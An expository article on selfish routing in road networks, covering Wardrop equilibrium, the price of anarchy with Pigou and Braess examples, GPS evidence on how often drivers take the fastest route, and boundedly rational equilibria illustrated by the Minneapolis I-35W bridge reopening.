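# Selfish routing with human drivers: bounded rationality and partial compliance with navigation advice

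## The perfectly rational driver and the traffic pattern it predicts

Selfish routing is a model of road traffic in which every driver takes the fastest route available and nobody coordinates the choices. Transport planners use it to forecast how traffic will spread over a road network, and game theorists use it to measure how much time drivers lose by choosing separately. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) traces the idea to Kohl in 1841 and to the economists Arthur Pigou and Frank Knight in the 1920s, though its mathematical form dates from the 1950s.

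Real drivers depart from the model in two ways. They often don't take the fastest route, and many now get their routes from a navigation app, whose advice they may not follow. How much these departures matter depends on which of the model's assumptions its predictions rely on.

### Roads, drivers and travel times

The model has a network of one-way roads that meet at junctions, and a fixed amount of traffic that must get from each origin to each destination. Each road $e$ has a latency function $\ell_e(x)$, which gives the travel time on the road when an amount of traffic $x$ uses it. The function must be continuous and must never fall as traffic grows. A wide road might take one hour whatever the traffic, so that $\ell(x) = 1$, while the time on a narrow one might rise in step with traffic, so that $\ell(x) = x$. Planners often use a curve named after the US Bureau of Public Roads,

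$$\ell(x) = t_0\left(1 + b\,(x/c)^p\right),$$

where $t_0$ is the time on the empty road, $c$ its capacity, and $b$ and $p$ are constants that set how sharply congestion bites.

The model treats traffic as a continuous quantity. Each driver is a vanishingly small part of it, so a driver who switches routes doesn't affect anyone else's travel time. The time on a route is the sum of the times on its roads. The total travel time of all drivers is $\sum_e x_e\,\ell_e(x_e)$, where $x_e$ is the amount of traffic on road $e$ and $\ell_e(x_e)$ is the time it takes to drive that road with that much traffic.

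Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) addressed a practical difficulty with this kind of forecast. Planners judged a proposed road by assuming that every vehicle would take the quickest route, but the vehicles that move to that route slow it down and make the forecast wrong. Wardrop proposed two criteria for how traffic would divide among the routes.

One is now called user equilibrium: a traffic pattern in which no driver could save time by switching route. Formally, let $f_P$ be the traffic on route $P$ and $\ell_P(f)$ the time that route takes under the traffic pattern $f$. Then $f$ is a user equilibrium if, for any two routes $P$ and $Q$ between the same origin and destination,

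$$f_P > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_P(f) \le \ell_Q(f).$$

If anyone uses $P$, no alternative is faster, so all the used routes between two places take equally long. Wardrop thought this criterion "quite a likely one in practice", since drivers would keep switching routes until switching no longer saved time. The other criterion is the system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total travel time. Wardrop called it the most efficient pattern, but gave no reason to expect drivers to produce it.

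According to *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010), planners adopted the equilibrium criterion and have used it ever since to set tolls and decide where to add capacity, and commercial software computes it for whole cities. New research still starts from it, including *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026), a paper on road tolls.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The definition is circular. Drivers' routes depend on travel times, and travel times depend on drivers' routes, so it is not obvious that any pattern satisfies the condition, or that only one does. Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten settled both questions in a book of 1956. They found a single function, now known as Beckmann's potential, whose minimum is the equilibrium:

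$$\Phi(f) = \sum_e \int_0^{x_e} \ell_e(s)\,ds.$$

Moving a small amount of traffic $\delta$ from route $P$ to route $Q$ changes the potential $\Phi$ by about $\delta\,(\ell_Q - \ell_P)$, because the derivative of each integral is the latency function itself. If $Q$ is faster than $P$, the move lowers $\Phi$. No move can lower $\Phi$ at its minimum, so no driver there has a faster alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. Conversely, $\Phi$ is convex (bowl-shaped) because latency functions never fall, so a traffic pattern where no small move can lower $\Phi$ must be a global minimum.

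Roughgarden (2007) shows in *Routing Games* that an equilibrium therefore always exists and that travel times at equilibrium are unique. An equilibrium exists because $\Phi$ is continuous and so reaches its minimum somewhere on the closed and bounded set of traffic patterns. If two different patterns both minimise $\Phi$, convexity forces $\Phi$ to be flat along the straight line between them, which can happen only if each road's latency is constant over the range where the two patterns differ. Every road then takes the same time in both patterns, and so does every driver's trip.

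Even when latencies strictly increase with traffic, the model determines how much traffic each road carries, but not how many drivers take each complete route. Suppose a journey has two stages, each with a choice of two identical roads, and half the traffic uses each road. The drivers who take the left-hand road in the first stage may all stay left in the second, all cross to the right, or split evenly. The traffic on each road is the same in all three cases, and all three are equilibria.

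The potential also shows what selfish drivers leave out. It counts traffic on a road as if drivers joined one at a time and each bore only the delay present on joining. Total travel time, $x\,\ell(x)$ on each road, also includes the delay that later arrivals impose on those already there. Adding one more driver to a road costs everyone together

$$\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x),$$

of which the new driver feels only the first term. A system optimum is what drivers would settle into if each of them minimised this whole sum.

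### Two networks with one unit of traffic

Pigou published the simplest case in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. One takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses it, and the other always takes one hour. The first road is never slower, and it is faster unless everybody is on it. So at user equilibrium everybody takes it and spends an hour, and total travel time is 1.

If a fraction $x$ of drivers takes the variable road and the rest take the constant one, total travel time is $x^2 + (1-x)$. The optimum is $x = 1/2$, where the total falls to its minimum of 0.75. Half the drivers then travel for half an hour and the other half for a full hour. Nobody is worse off than at equilibrium, but the pattern cannot last among selfish drivers because each driver on the constant road could save half an hour by switching roads.

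The German mathematician Dietrich Braess found a stranger example in 1968. Traffic goes from $s$ to $t$ through either $v$ or $w$. The roads $s \to v$ and $w \to t$ take $x$, and the roads $v \to t$ and $s \to w$ always take 1. By symmetry, half the traffic goes each way, and every trip takes $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$.

Suppose someone builds a link from $v$ to $w$ that takes no time to cross. The first driver to take the new route $s \to v \to w \to t$ spends $0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1$ hour on the trip, a third less than before, so others follow. Once all the traffic has moved, both variable roads take 1 hour and every trip takes 2 hours, half an hour longer than before the link was built. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would also take $1 + 1 = 2$ hours.

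If a share $y$ of the traffic uses the link and the rest divides evenly between the old routes, total travel time is $1.5 + y^2/2$. This is lowest at $y = 0$, so nobody uses the link at the optimum.

In Pigou's network, the optimum helps half the drivers and leaves the others' travel times unchanged, whereas in Braess's, every driver would gain from returning to the old pattern. Milchtaich (2001) found in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* that equilibria like Braess's, where another pattern would be better for every driver, can arise only in networks of certain shapes, which do not include a set of parallel roads.

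### The price of anarchy

In both examples, total travel time at equilibrium is 4/3 of the optimum (1 versus 0.75, and 2 versus 1.5). The price of anarchy is the worst-case value of this ratio. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that it is exactly 4/3 for linear latency functions, $\ell_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ with $a_e, b_e \ge 0$. This bound holds for networks of any size and layout.

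Correa and Stier-Moses give a proof of a few lines. Let $x_e$ be the equilibrium traffic on each road, $y_e$ the optimal traffic, and $C$ total travel time.

1. Freeze each road at its equilibrium travel time. Every driver is already on a fastest route, so no rearrangement can lower the total: $C(x) \le \sum_e y_e\,\ell_e(x_e)$.
2. The right-hand side charges the optimal traffic at equilibrium travel times instead of its own. On each road the difference is $a_e y_e (x_e - y_e)$. This is largest when $y_e = x_e/2$, where it equals $a_e x_e^2/4$, which is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium total $x_e\,\ell_e(x_e)$.
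3. Hence $C(x) \le C(y) + \tfrac14 C(x)$, and so $C(x) \le \tfrac43 C(y)$.

The result limits how much advice can relieve congestion. If latencies are linear and drivers start from user equilibrium, even perfect coordination can cut total travel time by at most a quarter, and often by less. Wardrop examined a hypothetical case with three routes and found the advantage of the optimum "not very great". Roughgarden and Tardos showed that equilibrium and optimum coincide when every road's latency is proportional to its traffic, so coordination cannot reduce total travel time in that case.

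The worst-case ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time is higher when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Suppose the travel time on Pigou's variable road is $x^4$ instead of $x$, four being the power planners usually use in the Bureau of Public Roads curve. The equilibrium total is still 1, but the optimum falls to about 0.465, a ratio of 2.15. That is the worst case for all polynomial latencies of degree four with no negative coefficients. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases. For latencies of any shape, Roughgarden and Tardos could prove only a different kind of guarantee, that selfish drivers spend no more time in total than optimally routed traffic of twice the volume would.

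The bound also applies only to total travel time, not to individual trips. More important here, it compares the optimum only with user equilibrium. If drivers are not at equilibrium, total travel time can exceed the optimum by more than a third even when every latency is linear. Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, show that no fixed ratio holds once drivers accept slightly slower routes.

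### What the driver must know and want

Wardrop's condition is a single line, but it packs in a good deal about the people it describes.

- They want one thing, a shorter trip. Wardrop conceded that the state of the roads and the comfort of the drive would also influence drivers, and left these "psychological factors" out because they were hard to allow for. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, worked with a longer list: money, time, the risk of an accident and the nuisance of congestion. They folded these into a single cost by supposing that each driver's choices are consistent, whether or not the driver is aware of the trade-offs.
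- They know how long every route takes under present traffic, including routes they have never driven, and they know it without error. Roughgarden and Tardos list this among the "unrealistic assumptions" of the basic model.
- They switch for any saving, however small. Looking for a better route costs them nothing.
- They take traffic as given, because none of them is big enough to affect it. Beckmann and McGuire set aside large trucking firms and the armed forces for this reason. The assumption matters: with a few players who each control an equal and noticeable share of the traffic, Roughgarden reports a worst-case ratio of 2.5 for linear latencies, instead of 4/3.
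- Conditions hold still long enough for everyone to finish adjusting. Daily rush-hour commuters probably come closest. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten themselves thought the idea of a static equilibrium "somewhat limited", as Boyce and colleagues recall.

Not all of this is necessary, because the condition restricts only which routes drivers end up on, not how they chose them. Commuters who found the fastest route by trial and error would satisfy it as well as commuters who calculated it. A driver who stays on a slower route, for whatever reason, violates it, and records of actual trips contain many such drivers.

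Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, criticised this general picture of choice in the 1950s, while others were building the theory of traffic equilibrium on it. Simon argued that people have limited information, time and powers of calculation, so they cannot compare every option. They decide what is good enough and stop searching when they find it, which Simon called satisficing. He called the wider idea bounded rationality. A commuter with a tolerable 25-minute drive may never discover that a 23-minute one exists. This can be reasonable, because the search might take more effort than saving two minutes a day is worth. Transport researchers have since applied the idea by giving drivers in their models a tolerance, the extra travel time they accept before switching to a faster route. They have also modelled habit and errors of perception.

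### Taking the fastest route and doing as told

Navigation advice introduces a second ideal driver, who always takes the recommended route. This obedient driver behaves like the rational one only when the recommended route is the one the rational driver would choose anyway. The two are easy to confuse because both are predictable and neither makes mistakes.

Fastest-route advice gives each driver the route that is quickest for that driver. If the advice is accurate, a perfectly rational driver and an obedient one take the same route. Following it therefore doesn't show that a driver is willing to give up time for others, so high compliance with an ordinary navigation app is weak evidence of how people would respond to advice to take a slower route for other drivers' benefit.

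System-optimal advice is meant to lower total travel time, but it may send some drivers on slower routes, so perfect rationality can conflict with perfect compliance. In Pigou's network, the adviser must tell half the drivers to take the constant road. Perfectly rational drivers refuse because they can see that the other road takes half an hour less. They would lose nothing compared with the equilibrium, but they compare the recommended road with the one open to them now. In Braess's network, the adviser tells everybody to stay off the free link. If everyone obeys, each driver's travel time is 1.5 instead of 2, but a driver who alone disobeys has a travel time of 1. If all the drivers are rational and know the travel times, they all disobey, and traffic returns to the equilibrium that the advice was supposed to improve on.

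A toll resolves the conflict by changing the rational driver's incentives. Suppose users of Pigou's variable road pay a toll that they value at half an hour. When half the traffic uses that road, the drive takes half an hour, so the time and toll together are equivalent to the travel time on the constant road, and nobody has a reason to switch. The drivers reach the system optimum without having to follow instructions. Advice can influence a rational driver only by providing new information, for instance about an accident ahead, so it has no effect on a driver who already knows everything. Designers of such advice impose an obedience constraint, the condition that a driver who receives a recommendation expects no gain from ignoring it.

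Textbooks do not always keep the two ideals apart. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) covers the system optimum, perception errors and bounded rationality together under the heading "Alternative Assignment Rules". The grouping makes mathematical sense because each is a rule for spreading traffic over a network. But only perception errors and bounded rationality describe what drivers might do if left alone. The system optimum needs someone else to choose the routes, and Boyce and colleagues accordingly describe it in terms of a central controller.

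| Model | Does the driver take the fastest route? | Does the driver obey advice? |
|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | Always | The model contains no advice |
| User equilibrium with tolls | Takes the cheapest route, counting the toll as time | The model contains no advice |
| System optimum under a central controller | Only if assigned to it | Always |
| Recommendations with an obedience constraint | Takes the route with the shortest expected time | Only when disobeying offers no expected gain |
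| Boundedly rational user equilibrium | Takes any route within the tolerance of the fastest | The basic model contains no advice |
| Stochastic user equilibrium | Takes the route that seems fastest, with random errors | The basic model contains no advice |

A forecast of the savings from system-optimal advice can easily mix rows of this table. If it uses user equilibrium for traffic before the advice and the system optimum for traffic after it, it assumes that drivers who previously would not accept a second's delay will accept half an hour's delay when asked. The predicted saving, up to a quarter of total travel time with linear latencies, is the most that advice could achieve from that starting point. The actual saving depends on how far drivers fall short of both perfect self-interest and full compliance.

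## How recorded routes compare with the fastest route

Boyles and colleagues note that Wardrop's condition, taken literally, rules out any route even a nanosecond slower than the fastest. Nobody expects drivers to be that exact. To predict traffic, researchers need to know how often drivers miss the fastest route and how much time they lose when they do. For decades, researchers had little evidence except surveys in which people described their usual routes. Some filled gaps in the descriptions with the shortest route, which assumed part of what they wanted to test. GPS recorders in cars later let researchers directly compare the routes people drove with the fastest ones.

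### How the test works

The most detailed comparison comes from Minneapolis–St. Paul. For *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) put recorders in volunteers' cars for up to 13 weeks in autumn 2008, around the reopening of a bridge over the Mississippi, and recovered usable records from 143 drivers. The recorders logged only positions and times, so the researchers had to work out which route each driver took and how long the other routes would have taken.

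1. They divided each record into trips, starting a new one whenever the engine stopped or the car stood still for five minutes. This gave 25,157 trips, of which 6,059 were commutes.
2. They assigned each position to a road, a step known as map matching. The nearest road is not always the right one, because a position may lie closer to a cross street or the opposite carriageway. Their algorithm therefore accepted only roads that joined up with the ones before and after.
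3. They estimated the travel time on every road in the region. The volunteers' own cars supplied the speeds, averaged over several weeks for each part of the day. A road with too few recorded passages got the average speed of its class.
4. They computed the fastest route for the driver's hour of departure and measured how much of the actual route differed from it.

Drivers took exactly the fastest route on 34% of trips. The share rises to 40% if up to 10% of the route is allowed to differ. Short trips raise both figures because they offer few real alternatives. Among commutes, which are longer, 13.5% matched the fastest route exactly and 21.7% matched it within the 10% margin.

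About half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route would have, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. But five minutes is about a fifth of the region's average 24-minute commute, and about 30% of commutes took at least 20% longer than necessary.

### Other cities and other yardsticks

Tang, Levinson and Cheng studied the same region in *An Empirical Study of the Deviation Between Actual and Shortest-Travel-Time Paths*, using data from a 2010–11 household travel survey. They summarise the earlier 2015 paper as showing that fewer than 40% of commuters took the fastest route, while 90% stayed within five minutes of it. In that paper, however, the 40% figure covers all types of trip, and the share of commuters who took the fastest route was considerably lower.

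Tang and colleagues' own sample is small. Strict filters left 124 car commutes by 58 people, and 35 of those commutes (28%) overlapped the fastest route by more than 90%. More than half of the 124 took over five minutes longer than the fastest route, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. Much of the difference probably comes from how travel times were measured. Tang and colleagues compared each driver's recorded time with an estimate for the fastest route by the navigation company TomTom, and TomTom's times ran somewhat lower than the recorded ones even on the same roads. The recorded times could also include parking, so even commuters who kept almost entirely to the fastest route appeared to lose time. Zhu and Levinson timed both routes with the same set of speeds, so their five-minute figure is the better guide.

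*Understanding individual routing behaviour* (Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2016) analyses 92,419 trajectories collected over 18 months from 526 private cars in four European cities. The tracking devices recorded a position only once a minute, which is too sparse for reliable map matching, so the researchers compared the shapes of the routes directly. They treated trips as the same route if the paths stayed within about 500 metres of each other, so a one-block detour did not count as a different route. Most drivers used only a few routes for a regular journey, and a third of regular journeys had just one. For 53% of regular journeys, the driver's favourite route was not the first choice of a popular online routing service. The service suggested up to three routes, and for 34% of regular journeys the driver had used none of them.

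Those percentages measure disagreement between drivers' routes and a routing service's suggestions, which is not quite the same as lost time. The service worked from typical traffic, and Lima and colleagues stress that its suggestions may not be the best routes in absolute terms. The percentages also don't show that drivers rejected advice, because the drivers may never have consulted the service.

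In the largest test, *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018) analysed about 190,000 taxi trips with passengers on a single weekday in Shenzhen, China. They estimated travel times from the taxis' own movements. About 28% of the trips exactly matched the fastest route under observed traffic, and 38% matched it within a 10% margin. Taxi drivers know the city well, but they are an imperfect stand-in for commuters because a passenger may dictate the route and the driver may have little interest in a short trip.

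| Sample | Trips | Exactly the fastest route | Fastest route within a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Levinson, all trips | 25,157 | 34% | 40% |
| Zhu and Levinson, commutes | 6,059 | 13.5% | 21.7% |
| Tang and colleagues, commutes | 124 | Not reported | 28% |
| Yildirimoglu and Kahraman, taxi trips | About 190,000 | 28% | 38% |

### How the method moves the result

Researchers have not agreed on how much overlap makes two routes the same, and the choice greatly affects how often recorded routes match the fastest one. In a separate exercise, Zhu and Levinson compared the distinct routes that 95 of their drivers took to work over three weeks with the computed fastest routes. The fastest routes matched 2% of the drivers' routes when every stretch of road had to agree, 9% when the required overlap was 90%, and 16% when it was 80%.

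Overlap is also a poor test of Wardrop's condition, because drivers can satisfy the condition and still have little overlap with the computed fastest route. In Braess's network without the extra link, the two routes take equally long, but a routing program returns only one of them. Half the drivers are on the other route and would count as having missed the fastest one, although none of them could save any time by switching. Real routes rarely tie exactly, but many come close, and then which one counts as the fastest depends on small errors in the estimated speeds. The time lost is a more direct measure, and by that measure the Minneapolis drivers did much better.

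Measurement errors can make drivers appear to lose more time than they do. A program that searches thousands of routes for the lowest estimated time will tend to pick one whose time it has underestimated, which exaggerates how much slower the other routes are. When speeds are averaged over several weeks, a driver who avoided a jam caused by an accident that morning appears to have taken a slow route for no reason. So does a parent who stopped for two minutes to drop off a child. Zhu and Levinson filled gaps in the GPS signal with the fastest path, which would make losses look smaller, but such gaps were rare. Tang and colleagues accept that mismeasurement plays a part but reject it as the main explanation.

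### Wrong about drivers, roughly right about roads

Planners mostly want to know how much traffic each road will carry, and the fastest-route model predicted this better in Shenzhen than its record on individual trips would suggest. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman assigned every taxi trip to the fastest route under observed traffic, counted the trips through each junction, and compared these counts with the actual ones. The predicted counts explained 89% of the variation in the actual counts ($R^2 = 0.89$), with no strong tendency to be too high or too low.

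The researchers ran the same comparison with two other rules. One sent each trip along the route that would be fastest on empty roads, and it accounted for 75% of the variation. The other approximated the system optimum by counting the delay that each vehicle imposes on others, and it accounted for 60%. The second figure deserves some caution because they had to infer the imposed delay from the spread of recorded travel times.

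The empty-road rule matched 37.6% of individual routes within the 10% margin, almost the same as the 38.2% for user equilibrium. Individual routes alone therefore could not show whether drivers responded to congestion. Across the network, the two rules clearly differed. The empty-road rule made its large errors along the main east–west roads, while the equilibrium rule's errors were scattered without an obvious pattern.

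A model can be wrong about most drivers and still predict traffic because individual deviations partly cancel. Suppose it assigns 600 of 1,000 drivers to a north bridge and 400 to a south bridge. If 200 drivers from each group take the other bridge, the model is wrong about 40% of the drivers but exactly right about the traffic on both bridges. An exact balance would be a coincidence, but rough balance is to be expected when drivers deviate independently and with no common direction. The net error from $N$ such drivers grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so it shrinks as a share of the traffic. The prediction might be off by about 10 drivers (10%) on a road with 100 of them, and by about 100 (1%) on a road with 10,000. A driver who fails the 10% test may also still spend most of the trip on the predicted roads, which further reduces the error.

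Deviations from the fastest route don't cancel out when drivers deviate in the same way. If most of them avoid the same awkward junction, a model that assumes they take the fastest route will overpredict traffic there, however many drivers it covers.

Yildirimoglu and Kahraman offer a different explanation, which is that user equilibrium does not determine which drivers take which complete routes. This can account for drivers who choose among equally fast routes, but not for drivers on slower ones. A comparison based on route overlap does not show how many of the Shenzhen mismatches were of each kind.

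The fit of 0.89 is also less impressive than it looks. The predicted and actual loads come from trips with the same origins and destinations, so any sensible routing rule will put heavy traffic near busy places. Even a rule that ignores congestion reached 0.75 for this reason. The equilibrium rule also started from observed travel times, which a planner forecasting the effect of a new road doesn't have. The study does support the finding that the fit improves from 0.75 to 0.89 when the rule routes drivers according to actual traffic.

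Some aggregate traffic figures barely depend on route choice. *Data-driven regional traffic simulation from heterogeneous mobility sources* (2026) simulated traffic in the Italian province of Forlì–Cesena, first with drivers taking the shortest distance and then with routes informed by GPS data. The daily rise and fall of traffic hardly changed, but the simulation matched vehicle counts on particular roads better when the routing rule favoured main roads. Matching the rush-hour peak is therefore weak evidence that a model has drivers' route choices right, and matching counts on individual roads is stronger evidence.

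Errors that cancel out may be harmless when a planner is deciding how large a road should be. They matter more for navigation advice, because the effect of a recommendation depends on the route the driver receiving it would otherwise have taken.

### Reasons for taking a slower route

A slower route can be a sensible choice for a driver who cares about more than average speed. Because the recorders didn't capture what drivers wanted, these numbers don't establish that drivers are irrational.

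Some drivers may pass up the fastest route for a more reliable one. Tang and colleagues imagine a road that takes 20 minutes on average but an hour on one unpredictable day each week. A commuter who must never be late would have to leave 40 minutes early every morning, and may prefer a street that is slower but steadier. It is less clear how many drivers make this trade. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) examined evening trips in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in the spring of 2022. Drivers between the university hospital area and a motorway interchange could take a highway or local roads through downtown. The highway was faster on average but slightly less predictable, and more drivers chose it. At most ten commuters a day made this trip, so the example shows only that drivers can favour the faster route when it is only slightly less reliable.

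The Minneapolis data offer little evidence that drivers also take slower routes to avoid turns. If the commuters had done this, they should have lost more time where the fastest route had many turns, but Tang and colleagues found no significant effect of that kind. Trips were slower when the drivers themselves made more turns.

The published version of the study, Tang and Levinson's *Deviation between Actual and Shortest Travel Time Paths for Commuters* (2018), has better evidence that drivers weigh time against other things. It found that commuters with flexible hours strayed further from the fastest route and that those with higher incomes strayed less. Both patterns make sense if people save time when it is worth more to them, but income and working hours also affect where people live and which roads they can use, which could also explain the patterns.

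Familiarity is harder to classify. Samson and Sumi (2019) interviewed 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, and many of them preferred routes they knew. A driver may like a familiar road for its own sake or not know a faster one. Searching often takes little time. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a driver who spends ten minutes exploring and saves 30 seconds a day recovers the time in 20 days. A commuter who never explores may be making a mistake, or may reasonably doubt that a shortcut exists.

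Lack of information seems a more likely explanation when the chosen route is worse in every visible respect. Zhu and Levinson describe a study by Morikawa and colleagues, which found taxi drivers in Nagoya, Japan, paying to use a toll road even when free alternatives were faster. Morikawa and colleagues suspected that the drivers did not know the network well enough or how reliable the alternatives were. However, all of these trips went to the airport, and airport passengers have an unusually strong reason to pay for certainty about when they will arrive.

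Any route without loops can be made to look rational, because some set of road travel times would make it the fastest. In *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) used this fact to model 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul, taken from a commercial navigation provider. They trained a neural network to assign each driver a perceived travel time for every road, so that the route taken came out as the fastest.

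In one case, two drivers made the same journey at the same hour. The fastest route took 11.5 minutes, but one driver chose a route that took 13.6 minutes and the other chose one that took 12.6. In the model, both drivers avoided the fastest route because they overestimated the travel time on its congested motorway on-ramp. The driver who took the longer detour also overestimated the time on a stretch near an interchange where vehicles change lanes across each other. But a driver who knew the exact times and hated merging would have chosen the same route.

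On trips not used to fit the model, the predicted and actual routes shared on average 67% of all the road segments that appeared in either, compared with 53% for the best of the older models. Removing the information about each driver's past driving style lowered this overlap by less than one percentage point. The drivers may still have had stable personal tastes that their speed and acceleration did little to reveal.

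Preferences of this kind make drivers' choices more reasonable, but they don't make the forecast accurate. If all drivers weigh time, comfort and reliability in the same way, a planner can still compute an equilibrium with a single cost like Beckmann and McGuire's. But the 4/3 bound then applies to that cost and no longer limits how many minutes drivers lose.

The other evidence is older than the Seoul trips. The Minneapolis data date from 2008 to 2011, before navigation apps became routine. Kim and colleagues assume that the Seoul drivers knew current travel times, but they could not tell which trips followed an app's directions, and they do not report how many took the fastest route. They say earlier research found that 40 to 60% of travellers take the fastest route, but they cite Zhu and Levinson, whose figures are lower. Apps may have raised the share since the Minneapolis data were collected,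 depending on how often drivers follow their directions.

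## Drivers who accept a route that is good enough

Most of the recorded drivers in Minneapolis did not take the fastest route, but they usually lost little time. The simplest way to allow for this is to keep Wardrop's model but assume that drivers switch routes only for a saving big enough to bother with, rather than for any saving. Mahmassani and Chang took the idea from Simon and introduced it to transport research in 1987. They gave each traveller an "indifference band", a margin of extra travel cost that the traveller accepts, and called a traffic pattern an equilibrium when every traveller's perceived cost lay within the band. Researchers now call this a boundedly rational user equilibrium.

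*Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium* (Di, 2014) assumes that drivers who accept a good enough route perceive travel times accurately and stay on slower routes out of inertia. A different model, stochastic user equilibrium, describes drivers who misjudge travel times and take whichever route looks fastest to them.

### Tolerance in minutes and in per cent

Tolerance comes in two forms. Transport researchers usually state it as an amount of time. With an absolute tolerance of $\varepsilon$ minutes, a traffic pattern $f$ is a boundedly rational user equilibrium if, for any two routes $P$ and $Q$ between the same origin and destination,

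$$f_P > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_P(f) \le \ell_Q(f) + \varepsilon.$$

Game theorists usually state it as a percentage of the fastest time, and call the result an approximate equilibrium:

$$f_P > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_P(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\ell_Q(f).$$

Both conditions reduce to Wardrop's when $\varepsilon = 0$, but they can differ a great deal for other values. A five-minute tolerance is half of a ten-minute trip but a twelfth of an hour's drive. *On the Price of Satisficing in Network User Equilibria* (Takalloo and Kwon, 2019) uses percentages because a route takes 10% longer if every road on it does, whereas an extra minute on every road adds as many minutes to the route as it has roads.

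In both forms, drivers compare their route with the fastest one under present traffic, not with the trip they would have had at user equilibrium. If all the routes slow down, a driver can be within the tolerance and still travel for far longer than they would if all drivers were perfectly rational.

### A range of patterns instead of one

Suppose the drivers in Pigou's network have an absolute tolerance of 0.1 hours, or six minutes. If a share $x$ of them takes the variable road, that trip takes $x$ hours. The rest stay on the one-hour road as long as switching would save them at most six minutes, which means $1 \le x + 0.1$, so any $x$ from 0.9 to 1 is an equilibrium. Total travel time, $x^2 + (1-x)$, rises from 0.91 at $x = 0.9$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so user equilibrium, where $x = 1$, is the worst pattern in the range. With a relative tolerance of 10%, the lowest possible $x$ is $1/1.1$, or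 about 0.909, and total travel time ranges from about 0.917 to 1.

In some networks, tolerance can only increase total travel time. If both roads take $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses them, user equilibrium divides the traffic evenly, which is also the system optimum, and total travel time is 0.5. A tolerance of 0.1 hours allows a split as uneven as 55 to 45, where the total is $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the worst total is $0.5 + \varepsilon^2/2$, so the increase is small because it grows with the square of the tolerance. In Pigou's network, the possible gain, $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$, is nearly proportional to the tolerance.

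Di shows that an equilibrium with tolerance always exists when latency functions are continuous, because a user equilibrium then exists and also satisfies the looser condition. Raising the tolerance can add equilibrium traffic patterns but never removes any. New routes can come into use when the tolerance passes critical values. In one of Di's examples, two units of traffic can use four parallel roads. The first road always takes 1, the second takes $1.5 + x$, and the other two each take $3 + x$, where $x$ is the traffic on that road. With no tolerance, everybody uses the first road. Some drivers may take the second road once the tolerance passes 0.5, and the other two stay empty until it passes 2.

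The set of equilibria is also generally not convex, as Lou, Yin and Lawphongpanich pointed out in 2010, so the average of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Suppose two parallel roads each take $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers using that road, and a third always takes 0.57 hours. Drivers accept any route within 0.1 hours of the fastest. A split of 45%, 55% and 0% is an equilibrium because the two used roads differ by exactly 0.1 hours. So is a split of 48%, 48% and 4%, because the third road is only 0.09 hours slower than the others. Halfway between them is a split of 46.5%, 51.5% and 2%, which is not an equilibrium because the third road is 0.105 hours slower than the first and its drivers would leave. Convexity fails because an unused route can be arbitrarily slow, but a route must be within the tolerance as soon as one driver takes it.

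Drivers' tolerance determines which routes they would accept, but not how likely they are to take each one, so the model gives no average forecast either. Planners instead look for the equilibria with the lowest and highest total travel time. Lou and colleagues used these extremes to design tolls that hold up in the worst case. The extremes are hard to find because the usual optimisation methods rely on convexity, which this problem lacks, and can stop at a traffic pattern that is worse than similar patterns but not the worst overall.

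When there is a range of equilibria, traffic can also depend on past conditions. Suppose one of two identical roads closes, everybody moves to the other, and then the first reopens. Perfectly rational drivers go back to an even split. Drivers with a tolerance of 0.1 hours stop switching once the reopened road is no more than 0.1 hours faster, which leaves it with 45% of the traffic instead of 50%, even though the network is the same as before the closure. Something like this may have happened in Minneapolis.

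### Estimating the tolerance of Minneapolis commuters

Mahmassani and colleagues first measured tolerance in the laboratory. Their subjects chose departure times and routes for a daily commute in a computer simulation. They kept the same departure time until they missed their preferred arrival time by more than a certain margin, which was usually smaller for late arrivals than for early ones. Di doubted that such experiments show how people actually commute, and studied a real bridge instead.

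The I-35W bridge over the Mississippi carried about 140,000 trips a day until it collapsed in 2007. Its replacement opened on 18 September 2008 and carried only about 100,000 a day. Total travel in the region had fallen only slightly, and traffic on the parallel I-94 bridge was back at its old level. Di thinks many drivers had settled on other routes and would not return to save a little time, but allows that there may be other reasons.

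To test this, Di used the GPS records of the 143 commuters whom Zhu and Levinson also studied, and compared each commuter's most-used route before the reopening with their most-used route after it. The test relied on the 78 who crossed the river, had complete records, and could save time by taking the new bridge. If they had been perfectly rational and cared only about time, all 78 would have switched, but 47 switched and 31 stayed.

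| | Switched to the new bridge | Stayed on the old route |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users of the collapsed bridge | 36 | 8 |
| Other commuters | 11 | 23 |
| Average time saved or available to save | 1.9 minutes (13.0%) | 1.0 minute (5.4%) |
| Smallest and largest saving | 2.6% and 34.4% | 0.4% and 25.2% |

The averages fit a threshold, since the commuters who stayed had less to gain. But the ranges overlap so much that no single threshold separates the two groups. In Di's regression, former users of the bridge also had about 15 times the odds of switching that other commuters with the same proportional saving had. This looks more like familiarity, or a lasting preference for the bridge, than a general indifference to small amounts of time.

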